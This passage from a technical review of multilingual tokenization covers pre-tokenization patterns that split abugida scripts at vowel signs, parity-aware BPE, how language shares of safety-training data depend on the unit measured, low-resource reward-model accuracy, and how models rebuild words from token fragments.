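The experiment's design may hide some of the disadvantages of longer encodings. Each model read the same text once, so the model with the longest Georgian encoding trained for 158,000 steps and the one with the shortest trained for 24,000. The additional computation may have compensated for a worse encoding. Even so, the result suggests that long byte sequences in Tamil and Georgian mainly increase the computation required, and that a model with enough computation can still learn from them.

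### Cuts at vowel signs

Regmi and colleagues found that the tokenizer they were building for English and Nepali needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed its training text contained too little Nepali, so they raised the share of Nepali twice, but the number of tokens per word did not change.

The problem was in pre-tokenization. Before BPE runs, most tokenizers cut the text into chunks called pre-tokens, mainly to prevent merges across word boundaries, such as a single token for *the cat*. Many use a pattern from GPT-2 that looks for a run of letters, a run of digits, or a run of other symbols. Vowel signs do not count as letters in Unicode, so the pattern treats them as other symbols:

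| Code point | Sound | Unicode category | How the pattern treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0928 | na | letter | letters |
| U+0947 | -e | mark | other symbols |
| U+092A | pa | letter | letters |
| U+093E | -ā | mark | other symbols |
| U+0932 | la | letter | letters |
| U+0940 | -ī | mark | other symbols |

Letters and marks alternate in नेपाली, so the pattern cuts it into six pre-tokens of one character each. BPE merges only within a pre-token, so it can't build a token for the whole word, or even for its first syllable. If the pattern counts marks as part of a word, as GPT-4o's does, the word stays in one pre-token.

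Regmi and colleagues prove that a text never has fewer tokens than pre-tokens. Before any merging, each pre-token contains at least one symbol. A merge replaces two neighbouring symbols in the same pre-token with one. It can reduce a pre-token to a single symbol but cannot make it disappear, and it cannot join symbols from different pre-tokens. After any number of merges, each pre-token therefore still contributes at least one token. In symbols, if *P*(*s*) is the number of pre-tokens in a text *s* and *T*(*s*) is the number of tokens, then

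*T*(*s*) ≥ *P*(*s*)

Dividing both sides by the number of words gives a minimum fertility. This minimum does not depend on vocabulary size or training text, so anyone can calculate it by running the pattern over a text, without training a tokenizer. For Nepali, it is 4.67 tokens per word with the letters-only pattern and 1.14 when the pattern includes marks.

A minimum is useful only if real tokenizers come close to it. To test whether they do, Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in whether the pattern included marks. They gave each tokenizer 65,536 entries and trained it on 2,000 MB of text, half in English and half in the other language. The first three columns of numbers are tokens per word.

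| Language | Minimum, letters only | Measured, letters only | Measured, letters and marks | Change in English tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 | +1.6% |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 | +2.2% |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 | +2.1% |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 | +2.2% |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 | +2.4% |

The letters-only tokenizers ended up at most 2.2% above the minimum. The pattern had already made almost every possible cut, so BPE could do little except join the bytes of single characters. English tokenization got slightly worse with the better pattern, although the English pre-tokens did not change, because once Nepali words can merge, they take vocabulary entries that English would otherwise get.

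When the researchers raised the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95%, fertility fell from 4.84 to 4.76 with the letters-only pattern and from 1.97 to 1.47 with the pattern that included marks. A tokenizer trained on only 5% Nepali, but whose pattern keeps words whole, needs less than half as many tokens as one trained on 95% Nepali that cuts at every vowel sign. Nepali would make up much less than 5% of the training text for a general multilingual tokenizer, so the benefit of including marks would probably be smaller.

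The letters-only pattern splits text into more pre-tokens in all 17 abugidas that Regmi and colleagues examined, from 1.47 times as many for Tibetan to 9.02 times as many for Thai. Languages in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese script have the same number either way.

The ratio is a poor measure of the harm. Thai has the highest ratio, but the letters-only pattern cuts 100 Thai characters into only 37 pieces, compared with 68 for Nepali and 74 for Khmer. Thai's ratio is high because Thai has no spaces between words, so the better pattern keeps whole phrases together, and few phrases are common enough to become tokens. Tibetan's ratio is low because both patterns cut at the punctuation mark between syllables.

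Modern Arabic and Hebrew prose largely avoids extra splitting by the letters-only pattern because it omits most vowel marks. When the marks are included, as in scripture and language textbooks, the pattern produces 6.5 times as many pre-tokens for an Arabic sentence and 6.1 times as many for a Hebrew one. A developer who tests a tokenizer only on news text would miss this increase.

Amharic avoids the problem even though its script is an abugida, because Unicode encodes each consonant-vowel combination as one letter. That probably helps explain why Qwen3's tokenizer, which uses a letters-only pattern, fragments Amharic much less than Odia and Burmese.

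Among published tokenizers, the pattern accounts for much of the difference in Nepali:

| Tokenizer | What counts as a word | Vocabulary entries | Nepali tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | letters only | 50,257 | 10.97 |
| GPT-4 | letters only | 100,277 | 6.98 |
| Qwen2.5 | letters only | 151,665 | 6.57 |
| Llama 3 | letters only | 128,256 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | letters and marks | 128,815 | 4.29 |
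| Mistral NeMo | letters and marks | 131,072 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4o | letters and marks | 200,019 | 2.32 |
| Gemma 2 | no letter rule | 256,000 | 3.13 |
| Sarvam-1 | no letter rule | 68,096 | 2.66 |
| BLOOM | no letter rule | 250,680 | 1.72 |

The minimum of 4.67 is for GPT-2's pattern, so Llama 3's 3.76 doesn't contradict the proof. Llama 3 uses a later version in which a run of letters can begin with one other symbol, so a vowel sign can stay attached to the consonant after it. This splits नेपाली into four pieces instead of six. The inequality still holds with a lower minimum, but some pieces oddly join the vowel of one syllable to the consonant of the next.

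The letters-only pattern is still common. Regmi and colleagues examined 3,479 models on Hugging Face. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models whose tokenizer they could classify, 63.3% use the pattern, and those models account for 72.5% of the downloads. Many developers probably never chose it, because Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's letters-only pattern by default. The count includes models that people use only for English, where the pattern does no harm. Some developers have already changed the pattern. Qwen3.5's, for example, includes marks.

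Regmi and colleagues tested whether the better pattern also improves the model by training three models with 268 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Nepali and English. They measured prediction in bits per byte (lower is better), the counterpart of the bits per character in the previous section.

| Pattern | Training tokens | Nepali, bits per byte | English, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
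| Letters only | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 | 1.1706 |
| Letters and marks | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 | 1.1490 |
| Letters only | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 | 1.1342 |

With equal numbers of tokens, the model with the better pattern predicts Nepali 4.4% better, but it also processes more text because its tokens are longer. The model in the last row processes the same text as the one above it but uses 59% more computation. It does better in English, as expected from the extra computation, but 0.65% worse in Nepali.

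Regmi and colleagues admit that this last gap is small and base their argument on its direction. But each model was trained only once, so the direction could also be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the better pattern gave about the same result in Nepali with 63% of the computation.

Another way to reduce splitting is to change the units that BPE merges. *When Multilingual Evaluation Assumptions Fail* (H and De Nardi, 2026) compared ordinary BPE with a method that merges written syllables, using models that classify whether a text expresses polarized views. Nepali scored up to 27 points lower on a 100-point scale with BPE than with the syllable method. The paper reports that English was largely unaffected, but English used BPE in both conditions, so little change was possible. Training was also less stable with BPE, and part of the 27-point gap may come from runs that went badly.

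### Competition for vocabulary entries

DeepSeek-V3's pattern keeps Nepali words whole, but its tokenizer still uses 4.29 tokens per word, nearly four times the minimum for that kind of pattern. Regmi and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of Devanagari in the tokenizer's training text, which leaves few merges for Nepali.

The simplest fix is to balance the amount of training text across languages. In *BHARATI*, Kumaresan, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenizer with 32,000 entries on English and six Indian languages, using 56 to 136 MB of text for each. On 490 test sentences, it used about 25% fewer tokens for the Indian languages than the tokenizer of mBART-50, an older multilingual model. The test sentences are about classical Indian learning, which the researchers deliberately included in the training text, so the advantage could be smaller on everyday text.

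Equal amounts of text do not guarantee equal token counts, because some languages need more merges than others. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, change the merge rule instead. They use a large training sample with a language label on each text, and a small set of parallel sentences. Each merge then takes four steps:

1. Count the tokens that each language currently needs for the parallel sentences.
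2. Choose the language that needs the most.
3. Find the most frequent adjacent pair in that language's part of the training sample.
4. Add the pair to the vocabulary and merge it everywhere it occurs, in all languages.

In the toy sample from the first section, ordinary BPE left *кот* as single letters because the word occurred only once. Parity-aware BPE would merge к + о as soon as the Russian parallel sentences needed more tokens than the English ones, even if the pair was rare overall. This changes only how the vocabulary is built, and the finished tokenizer applies its merges like any other BPE tokenizer.

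With 30 languages and 128,000 vocabulary entries, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007. Both tokenizers averaged about 36 tokens per sentence across all the languages, because decreases in some languages offset increases in others. Average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08.

That result is the best case; with 60 languages and a different training sample, the coefficient fell from 0.144 to 0.083, and the average rose from about 45 to 47 tokens per sentence. A hybrid version uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges and the new rule for the rest. With 60 languages, it lowered the coefficient to 0.100 and added less than one token per sentence, so a developer who wants to protect English and other large languages can get most of the benefit while adding fewer tokens.

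The parallel sentences that guided the merges came from the same collection as the test sentences, so token counts may be less equal on other kinds of text. The method does not need many parallel sentences. With 100, the coefficient was 0.014, still far below that of ordinary BPE.

Foroutan and colleagues also trained three 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one with ordinary BPE and two with hybrid versions, and tested them in 22 languages. With the plain hybrid tokenizer, average scores rose in 14 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. English rose from 43.0% to 44.2%, and Persian fell from 42.8% to 39.2%. In Bengali, all three models scored about as well as random guessing, so the test could not have detected a difference. These results give no sign that fairer token counts make a model worse, but they don't show an improvement either.

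The new rule cannot remove the limits set by pre-tokenization. If the pattern cuts Nepali at every vowel sign, Nepali soon reaches its minimum token count but stays the worst-off language, so the algorithm would keep choosing it and waste vocabulary entries. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits how often the algorithm can choose the same language. With 30 languages, none can receive more than about 7 of any 100 consecutive merges. This prevents the waste, but Nepali still needs too many tokens.

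### Differences that remain with one language per tokenizer

Competition between languages cannot explain the whole gap. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on 300 MB of text in a single language. They compared tokenizers with the same vocabulary size by counting tokens on the FLORES-200 translations. Some languages still needed many more tokens than others, and English needed among the fewest.

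Giving languages with high byte premiums proportionally more text made no difference. The researchers then tested which properties predicted token counts at a vocabulary of 65,536. Overlap between the tokens in the training and test texts accounted for 24% of the variation between languages, average token length for 17%, and the proportion of spaces for 16%. Together, the three accounted for only 30%. Token length is almost the same measure as token count, since longer tokens mean fewer of them.

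Correlations like these do not show what would reduce the gap, so Arnett and colleagues tried several changes:

- For seven languages with very high counts, including Khmer, Burmese and Chinese, they trained new tokenizers on translated text that matched English text in content. Token counts fell by about 1%. The strongest predictor was therefore not an important cause, at least for these languages.
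- Giving every language the same larger vocabulary lowered all the counts but did not significantly reduce the differences between them.
- Giving each language a different vocabulary size, chosen to reach the same token count, worked much better. The variance between languages was about 15% of what it was with equal vocabularies.
- Allowing merges across spaces, so that a common phrase can become one token, lowered both the average count and the differences.

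Spaces affect token counts for the same reason vowel signs do. Most tokenizers cut at every space, so a text has at least as many tokens as words. This minimum is higher for a language that uses many short words than for one that expresses the same content in a few long words, and a larger vocabulary cannot lower the minimum.

Merging across spaces can increase the number of tokens per sentence when the vocabulary is small, probably because entries for whole phrases leave too few for ordinary words. Kim and Jung tried a similar method on a shared vocabulary of 32,000 entries. It lowered the Gini coefficient by 12% but raised the average from 72 tokens per sentence to 74, and English from 31 to 33. Arnett and colleagues tested merging across spaces only with vocabularies of more than 64,000 entries.

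After these changes, the number of characters a language needs for the same content and the number of bytes per character still predicted token counts. A better encoding could remove the effect of bytes. The number of characters depends on the language and its spelling, so no tokenizer can change it.

Which language is at a disadvantage, Chinese or English, depends on whether a model processes tokens or bytes. Chinese needs slightly fewer bytes than English for the same content, but *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) found that a tokenizer trained only on Chinese still splits a Chinese sentence into more tokens than an English one. The training text matched the English in content, so a shortage of Chinese text cannot be the reason.

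Arnett and colleagues did not train language models with their tokenizers, so their results cover only the length of tokenized text and the cost of processing it. It is an open question whether giving a language its own, larger vocabulary would also produce a better model.

### What more text can fix

More text helps a language when it raises that language's share of the tokenizer's training sample, but the sample's total size matters much less. When Kim and Jung halved their sample but kept its 101 languages in the same proportions, the inequality between languages hardly changed.

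Limiting each language to 50 MB of data cut the share of English from 29% to 1%. The average number of tokens needed across 204 languages fell by 5% to 7%, depending on the tokenizer, but English needed 19% to 20% more tokens, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean together needed 35% to 40% more. When the vocabulary size is fixed, reducing the number of tokens one language needs usually increases the number another needs.

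The seven languages in Tibetan, Myanmar, Ol Chiki and Tifinagh script changed by less than 4%. Most of these scripts are used by none of the 101 languages, so there was no text in them to rebalance. Judging by Sarvam-30B's low token count for Santali, adding text in these scripts could help a great deal.

More text doesn't help a language whose words the pattern cuts at every vowel sign. It can make up for long byte sequences in a BPE tokenizer, once the language has enough merges to cover its common characters, but not in a byte-level model. It also can't change how many words or characters a language needs. Before collecting more text, a developer can calculate the minimum for the current pattern. If the tokenizer is already close to that minimum, as with Nepali (4.78 against a minimum of 4.67), only a new pattern will help.

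The developer also has to include the text before finalizing the vocabulary. After that, further training can improve the model in a language but cannot lower that language's token counts unless the developer adds vocabulary entries and trains a vector for each.

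## How much training each script receives

After fixing the tokenizer, the developer decides how much text in each language to use for pretraining and safety training. Each language's share of that text depends on the unit used to measure it.

### Four ways to state a share

Developers can measure a dataset in examples, content, tokens or bytes. An example is one training item, such as a document in pretraining or a prompt and its response in safety training. Content means how much the text says, measured here by the length of its English translation. Suppose a language has *n* examples whose English translations average *c* tokens. If the language has a token premium of *P* and a byte premium of *b*, and an English token averages *k* bytes, the language contributes:

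- *n* examples
- *nc* units of content
- *ncP* tokens
- *ncbk* bytes

The language's share is its amount divided by the total for all languages. In a dataset of only Burmese and English, the Burmese premiums given earlier for GPT-4's tokenizer (11.70 for tokens, 3.51 for bytes) lead to these shares:

| What the two languages have in equal amounts | Burmese share of tokens | Burmese share of bytes | Burmese share of content |
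|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| Bytes | 77% | 50% | 22% |
| Content | 92% | 78% | 50% |

A dataset that is half Burmese by token count is only 8% Burmese by content. If the examples are translations of each other, Burmese also makes up 8% of the examples. Otherwise, its share of examples also depends on how much content each example contains.

Real projects use several of these units. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) gives each language's share of the training data in bytes. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) includes a baseline that samples languages in proportion to their token counts. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) counts examples for translation training, with up to 13 million sentence pairs per language. Tokenizer samples are also measured in different units. *Teuken-7B-Base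 & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports using an equal number of documents for each of 24 languages, while *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives roughly 93 million words per language for 35 languages.

The amount of content in a language's training data is hard to measure because most of the text has no English translation. One way to estimate it is to divide the language's bytes by its byte premium, which is the number of bytes it needs for each byte of English with the same content. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, used models whose developers had sized the training data this way. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English got 30 MB of text when English got 10 MB.

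### An illustration with safety data

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 10,000 English safety examples that average 250 tokens, 50 for the prompt and 200 for the response. The developer wants to add translations into a language with a token premium of 8 and a byte premium of 2.5. With that token premium, a translated example averages 2,000 tokens.

| Rule for the second language | Examples | Tokens |
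|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as English | 1,250 | 2.5 million |
| Same number of bytes | 4,000 | 8 million |
| Same number of examples | 10,000 | 20 million |

Consider a language that needs eight times as many tokens as another for the same text. If both get the same number of training tokens, it gets one eighth as many examples, so the model sees far fewer kinds of harmful request in it. Matching the number of examples instead means training on eight times as many tokens in that language, which takes at least eight times as much compute.

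Longer examples can also exceed the maximum sequence length, which is the most tokens the training program accepts in one example. If the limit is 2,048 tokens, a translated example fits only if its English version has at most 256 tokens. The English versions average 250 tokens, so many translations would be too long, while nearly all the English originals would fit.

Programs that shorten examples over the token limit usually cut the end. A flat refusal at the start of the response would remain, but a later explanation or safer alternative might be lost. If the two responses in a preference pair differ only after the cut, the reward model receives identical texts and gives them the same score. The loss is then always −log σ(0), or about 0.69, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Long conversations could reach the limit, though short prompts with short refusals rarely would. Raising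 the limit requires more memory and computation.

The weight of each language also depends on how the training program averages the loss, the penalty for each predicted token. It can add up the losses of all response tokens in the dataset and divide by the number of tokens. Or it can first average within each example and then average the examples. The first method gives every token the same weight, and the second gives every example the same weight. The second language's share of the total weight is then:

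| | Average over tokens | Average over examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 50% | 11% |
| Equal examples | 89% | 50% |

A response's influence on the model depends on its loss per token as well as these weights. Suppose the English response has an average loss of 1 per token, or 200 in total. That total is −log of the probability the model gives to the whole response, and splitting the text into more tokens doesn't by itself increase it. If the model predicted the translation equally well, the translation's 1,600 tokens would also have a total loss of 200, or 0.125 each.

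When the program averages over tokens, the two responses then contribute equally to the loss. When it averages over examples, they contribute 1 and 0.125, so the second language supplies a ninth of the total. By this measure, using equal numbers of examples and averaging over tokens treats the two languages most alike, even though the second language gets 89% of the weight. In practice, a model usually predicts a low-resource language less well than English, which raises that language's contribution under either method.

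*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* corrects for a similar problem in pretraining by dividing the loss for each language family by the loss of a model trained on that family alone. This compensates for differences that come from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

### What developers publish

Most safety training data is in English or Chinese, according to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviews 24 top-ranked models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it. The Llama 3 report gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource.

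Safety research has a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues surveyed computational-linguistics venues and found that 118 safety papers from 2024 covered only English and 35 covered other languages. Half of the English-only papers from 2020 to 2024 never named the language they studied. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) found that 189 of 207 safety studies used only or mainly English.

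In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and report that several identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. They add that preference data from native speakers is scarce. Many safety datasets are translated from English and can miss harms specific to a culture. The reviewers also say that fragmented tokenization makes refusals less reliable in underrepresented scripts, but they cite no study for this.

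The datasets in the review are measured in examples. One has 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, but converting that number into tokens requires knowing the length of the examples and choosing a tokenizer. The number of examples is also a poor guide to their value. In one Hindi study, 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Lucas and colleagues put English at 92.65% of GPT-3's pretraining tokens. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives 93% as a share of words. If words are the right unit, English's share of tokens was probably lower, because most other languages need more tokens per word.

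*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did not disclose which languages were in the safety data for Llama 2's chat model. Anyone can count how many tokens a Khmer refusal takes, because the tokenizer is public, but no one outside Meta can work out how many Khmer refusals, if any, were in the model's safety data. Outsiders therefore can't calculate any of the four shares for that data. If the model behaves less safely in Khmer, they can't determine how much of the difference comes from missing safety examples and how much from tokenization.

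Researchers often estimate a language's share of pretraining data from its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Common Crawl share indicates how much text a developer could have collected, but developers filter and reweight the archive and add other sources.

### Reward models in low-resource languages

At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lucas and colleagues reported that reward models pick the better of two responses only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, while random guessing would get 50%. A reward model that guesses gives reinforcement learning no useful training signal.

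Lucas and colleagues say that the figure comes mainly from *The Language Barrier* and needs replication on more languages. In that paper, Shen and colleagues started with HH-RLHF, a set of English response pairs in which people had marked the response they preferred. They machine-translated it into four high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu), then trained one reward model, starting from Llama 2 7B, on all the versions combined.

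The reward model chose the preferred response 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages, including English, and 49.4% in the low-resource ones. A training method meant to strengthen reward models raised these rates to 65.9% and 49.9%. Balanced training data was therefore not enough to teach the model preferences in the low-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues think the cause is too little text in these languages during pretraining. To test this, they repeated supervised safety training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The extra pretraining lowered the rate of harmful responses by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them did not narrow.

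The translations may also be responsible. The difference between a good and a bad response can be subtle, and if a poor translation erases it, no reward model could do better than chance. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the translations add noise. Bilingual readers could test whether the differences survived by trying to pick the preferred response in the translated pairs.

The reward model was not very good in any language. Shen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on example responses, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward model. The reinforcement learning made the results worse for both groups of languages, so even 63.3% accuracy was apparently too low. Lucas and colleagues write that low-resource accuracy stays at chance regardless of model size, but this experiment used only one size.

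Lucas and colleagues also state that fragmentation does not explain the failure, but they do not test this experimentally. Hausa, Igbo and Kamba use Latin letters, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation. But tokenizers can fragment text in Latin script too, and Shen and colleagues do not give token counts. A test would need either each language's accuracy and token premium, or two reward models trained on the same pairs with different tokenizers.

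Lucas and colleagues tested 20 harmful-content classifiers on English dialects, which share a script and much of their pretraining data. Accuracy averaged 82.8% for Standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other dialects. Training on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to at most 0.2 points, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six dialects. Lucas and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as a limit on what later training can repair. The reduction in the overall gap seems at least as important, because it suggests that later training can achieve a lot when the model already knows the language well.

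### Whether fragmentation lowers accuracy

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fertility, the number of tokens per word, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Professional translators prepared the questions, which cover five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. For each of ten models and each subject, the paper fits a line that predicts accuracy from fertility.

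All 50 lines slope downwards, meaning that accuracy falls as fertility (the number of tokens per word) rises. The slope is statistically significant for 24 lines, and for 12 after correcting for multiple tests. The steepest is for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics, where each additional token per word is associated with 18.5 points lower accuracy. Others are nearly flat, and for 14 lines, fertility explains less than a tenth of the variation between languages.

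The 50 results are not independent, because they come from the same few languages and many of the models probably learned from similar web text. Lundin and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training data. Languages that are rare on the web tend to have both problems, so high fertility and low accuracy would occur together even if fragmentation did no harm.

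In the paper's own results, accuracy differs widely between two models with the same fragmentation. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base and tokenizer as DeepSeek V3. R1 averages 67.1% in the African languages and V3 averages 54.0%, while in English they score 90.0% and 88.4%. The gap to English is 23 points for R1 and 34 for V3. The fertility slope is also flatter for R1 in four of the five subjects. Fragmentation might still lower R1's accuracy, but it clearly doesn't set a fixed limit on how accurate a model can be.

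In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) survey earlier work and argue that performance gaps between languages come mostly from design choices, and that few languages are inherently harder to model. The causes they list are tokenization, the amount of text a model sees in each language, and interference between very different languages that share parameters. They note that gaps often shrink when researchers equalize tokenization, encoding and the amount of text.

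The survey gives good reasons to doubt that fragmentation is the only cause, but it doesn't establish how much each cause contributes. Its evidence on tokenization includes *The Token Tax*, which doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Shani and colleagues recommend adjusting the amount of training text for differences in bytes. Giving each language the same number of bytes would not be enough, because Burmese would still get only 22% of the content.

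Arnett and Bergen tested statistically why models do worse in languages that build long words from many parts, such as Turkish. The gap was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.077) in models whose training data had been adjusted for byte premiums, and they concluded that earlier studies had mismeasured the amount of data. That *p*-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it is weak evidence that the gap is gone. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) disputes their conclusion.

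*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares fragmentation and the amount of web data as predictors in 30 languages. It measures how strongly the model's hidden states express its assistant persona and how closely that pattern matches the English one. A language's share of Common Crawl predicted both measures after controlling for fragmentation, while fragmentation predicted only the match with English after controlling for the share. This suggests that data has the stronger influence, though the result may not apply to accuracy.

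The best evidence comes from training models that differ only in their tokenizer. Meister and colleagues trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 54 tokenizers on a fixed mixture of 31 languages. For the same language, tokenizers that used more tokens per word generally produced models with higher error, measured in bits per byte. The choice of tokenizer also mattered more for languages with less training text, although those languages often had different scripts as well.

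As with the Nepali models, part of this effect comes from the amount of text, since shorter tokens hold less of it. Meister and colleagues tried four adjustments for the number of bytes each model was trained on, and the link between better compression and lower error was significant under only one of them. Tokenization was still related to error in other ways, as about three fifths of the significant correlations between a tokenizer measure and error in a single language held after an adjustment for bytes.

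The choice of languages can reverse the result. In the earlier tests with TokEval, Meister found that more tokens per word was associated with higher error across the 31 training languages, but with lower error across 215 languages, most of which the models were not trained on. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments that also disagree. In one, better compression was associated with better performance, especially for small models and text-generation tasks. In another, a tokenizer designed to minimize the number of tokens did not produce better models.

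These experiments mostly measure how well small models predict text. In the study by Meister and colleagues, models scored near chance on several reasoning and reading comprehension tests whichever tokenizer they used, so those tests could not show whether fragmentation makes a capable model worse at answering questions.

Reducing fragmentation can also increase a model's error when a language has little text. In the Salamandra report, training the tokenizer on equal amounts of text from each language greatly reduced the number of tokens per word for languages such as Basque. But when Meister and colleagues gave 30 languages equal weight in the tokenizer's training sample, average error rose for the 15 that had been smallest. When they instead gave the largest shares to the languages with the least model training data, Tamil received the most tokenizer text and its error rose the most, by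 0.267 bits per byte. In a run that never repeated a document, the increase was 0.14. Meister and colleagues suspect that there was too little Tamil text to train the vectors for all the new vocabulary entries.

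## How models rebuild words from fragments

Training models with different tokenizers shows how well they predict text, but not what they do with the fragments. Some researchers have looked for the answer in the hidden states. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of *northeastern*, which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of the four pieces means north or east, so the model has to work out the word from the combination. This is detokenization, and it has two steps:

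1. Attention carries information from the earlier fragments to the last one, the only position with access to all of them. The hidden state at *astern* receives information about *n*, *ort* and *he*.
2. The feed-forward layer, the part of each layer that transforms every position separately, combines this information with what is already at *astern* into a representation of the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues found a sign of this process in two Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, information about the individual tokens fades quickly in the early layers. This would be expected if the model were replacing that information with a representation of the whole word.

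### Decoding a word from its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed the two-step account in *From Tokens to Words*, based mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. They ran English Wikipedia text through the model and took the hidden state at the last token of each multi-token word. They then inserted that single vector into a new prompt in which they asked the model to repeat a word twice. If the model wrote out the whole word, the vector must have contained enough information to identify it.

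Most words could be decoded this way after three to five layers, though some took up to 15. The best layers, 5 to 7, each gave the right word about 64% of the time. No layer worked for 22.6% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has no stored representation of these words. Alternatively, the hidden state may contain the word in a form that works in ordinary text but not in this kind of prompt.

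To find evidence for the first step, they measured attention from the last token of a two-token word to its first token. In the first two or three layers, this attention is higher than that from a one-token word to the word before it. It then falls by up to 90%.

For the second step, they split one-token words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing*, and checked whether the hidden state at *ing* came to match the vector for *eating*. It did for 85% of the words. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that pointed to the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, the match rate fell to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

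The deletions also made the model less accurate on factual questions. It named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was one token and 88% of the time when the name was split in two. Deleting the outputs that pointed to the country lowered accuracy on split names to 41%, while random deletions lowered it to 74%. In this test, splitting a familiar name reduced accuracy by seven points when detokenization was working, and by much more when it was disrupted.

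### Separating the two steps

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the two steps separately. They also artificially split English words that exist as single tokens, so that each split word could be compared with its intact version. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two versions' hidden states near the end of the model, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

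Models rebuild words from some splits much better than from others. *Po* + *or* ends up close to *poor* (0.91), but *err* + *or* does not end up close to *error* (0.48). Busigin and Pinter collected over 12,000 pairs like this one, each with a successful and a failed split that share a fragment. They used activation patching, copying one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one. If the component matters, the failed run should move towards the successful run's word, so that *err* + *or* ends up resembling *poor*.

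| Shared fragment | Example of a successful split | Example of a failed split | Gap closed by patching layer-1 attention | Gap closed by patching one feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | *po* + *or* | *err* + *or* | 53% | at most 28% |
| First | *fo* + *lder* | *fo* + *od* | 1% | 53% |

Layers are counted from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer. When the first fragments differ, most of the effect comes from attention, which brings in information about those fragments. When the first fragments are the same, attention delivers nearly the same information in both runs, and the difference comes from how the feed-forward layer combines it with the last fragment. The attention patch has little effect on ordinary phrases. It closed 6% of the gap for pairs such as *the cat* and *a cat*, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

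Models need more layers to rebuild longer words, but not in proportion to their length. Most of the first fragment's information has reached the last position by layer 2 in two-token words and by layer 6 in six-token words, and layer 6 is only a fifth of the way through the model. The fragments in between relay the information, each over two or three layers.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the number of layers they took depended on how the model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers. These include Llama and most other recent models. Older designs that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suspect that these older models must first determine which token comes just before each one, but they have not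 tested this.

A simple probe can predict from the early layers whether a split will succeed. At layer 2 of Llama 2, it ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for words on their own and 97% for words in sentences. These figures come from the best and worst fifths of the splits, so the probe would probably do worse on those in between.

Failed splits also change the output. For the best fifth of splits, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth. Splitting at a meaningful boundary does not guarantee success. *Ad* + *vanced* works well, but after *advance* + *d* the model predicts continuations such as *raft* and *iet*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of *draft* or *diet*.

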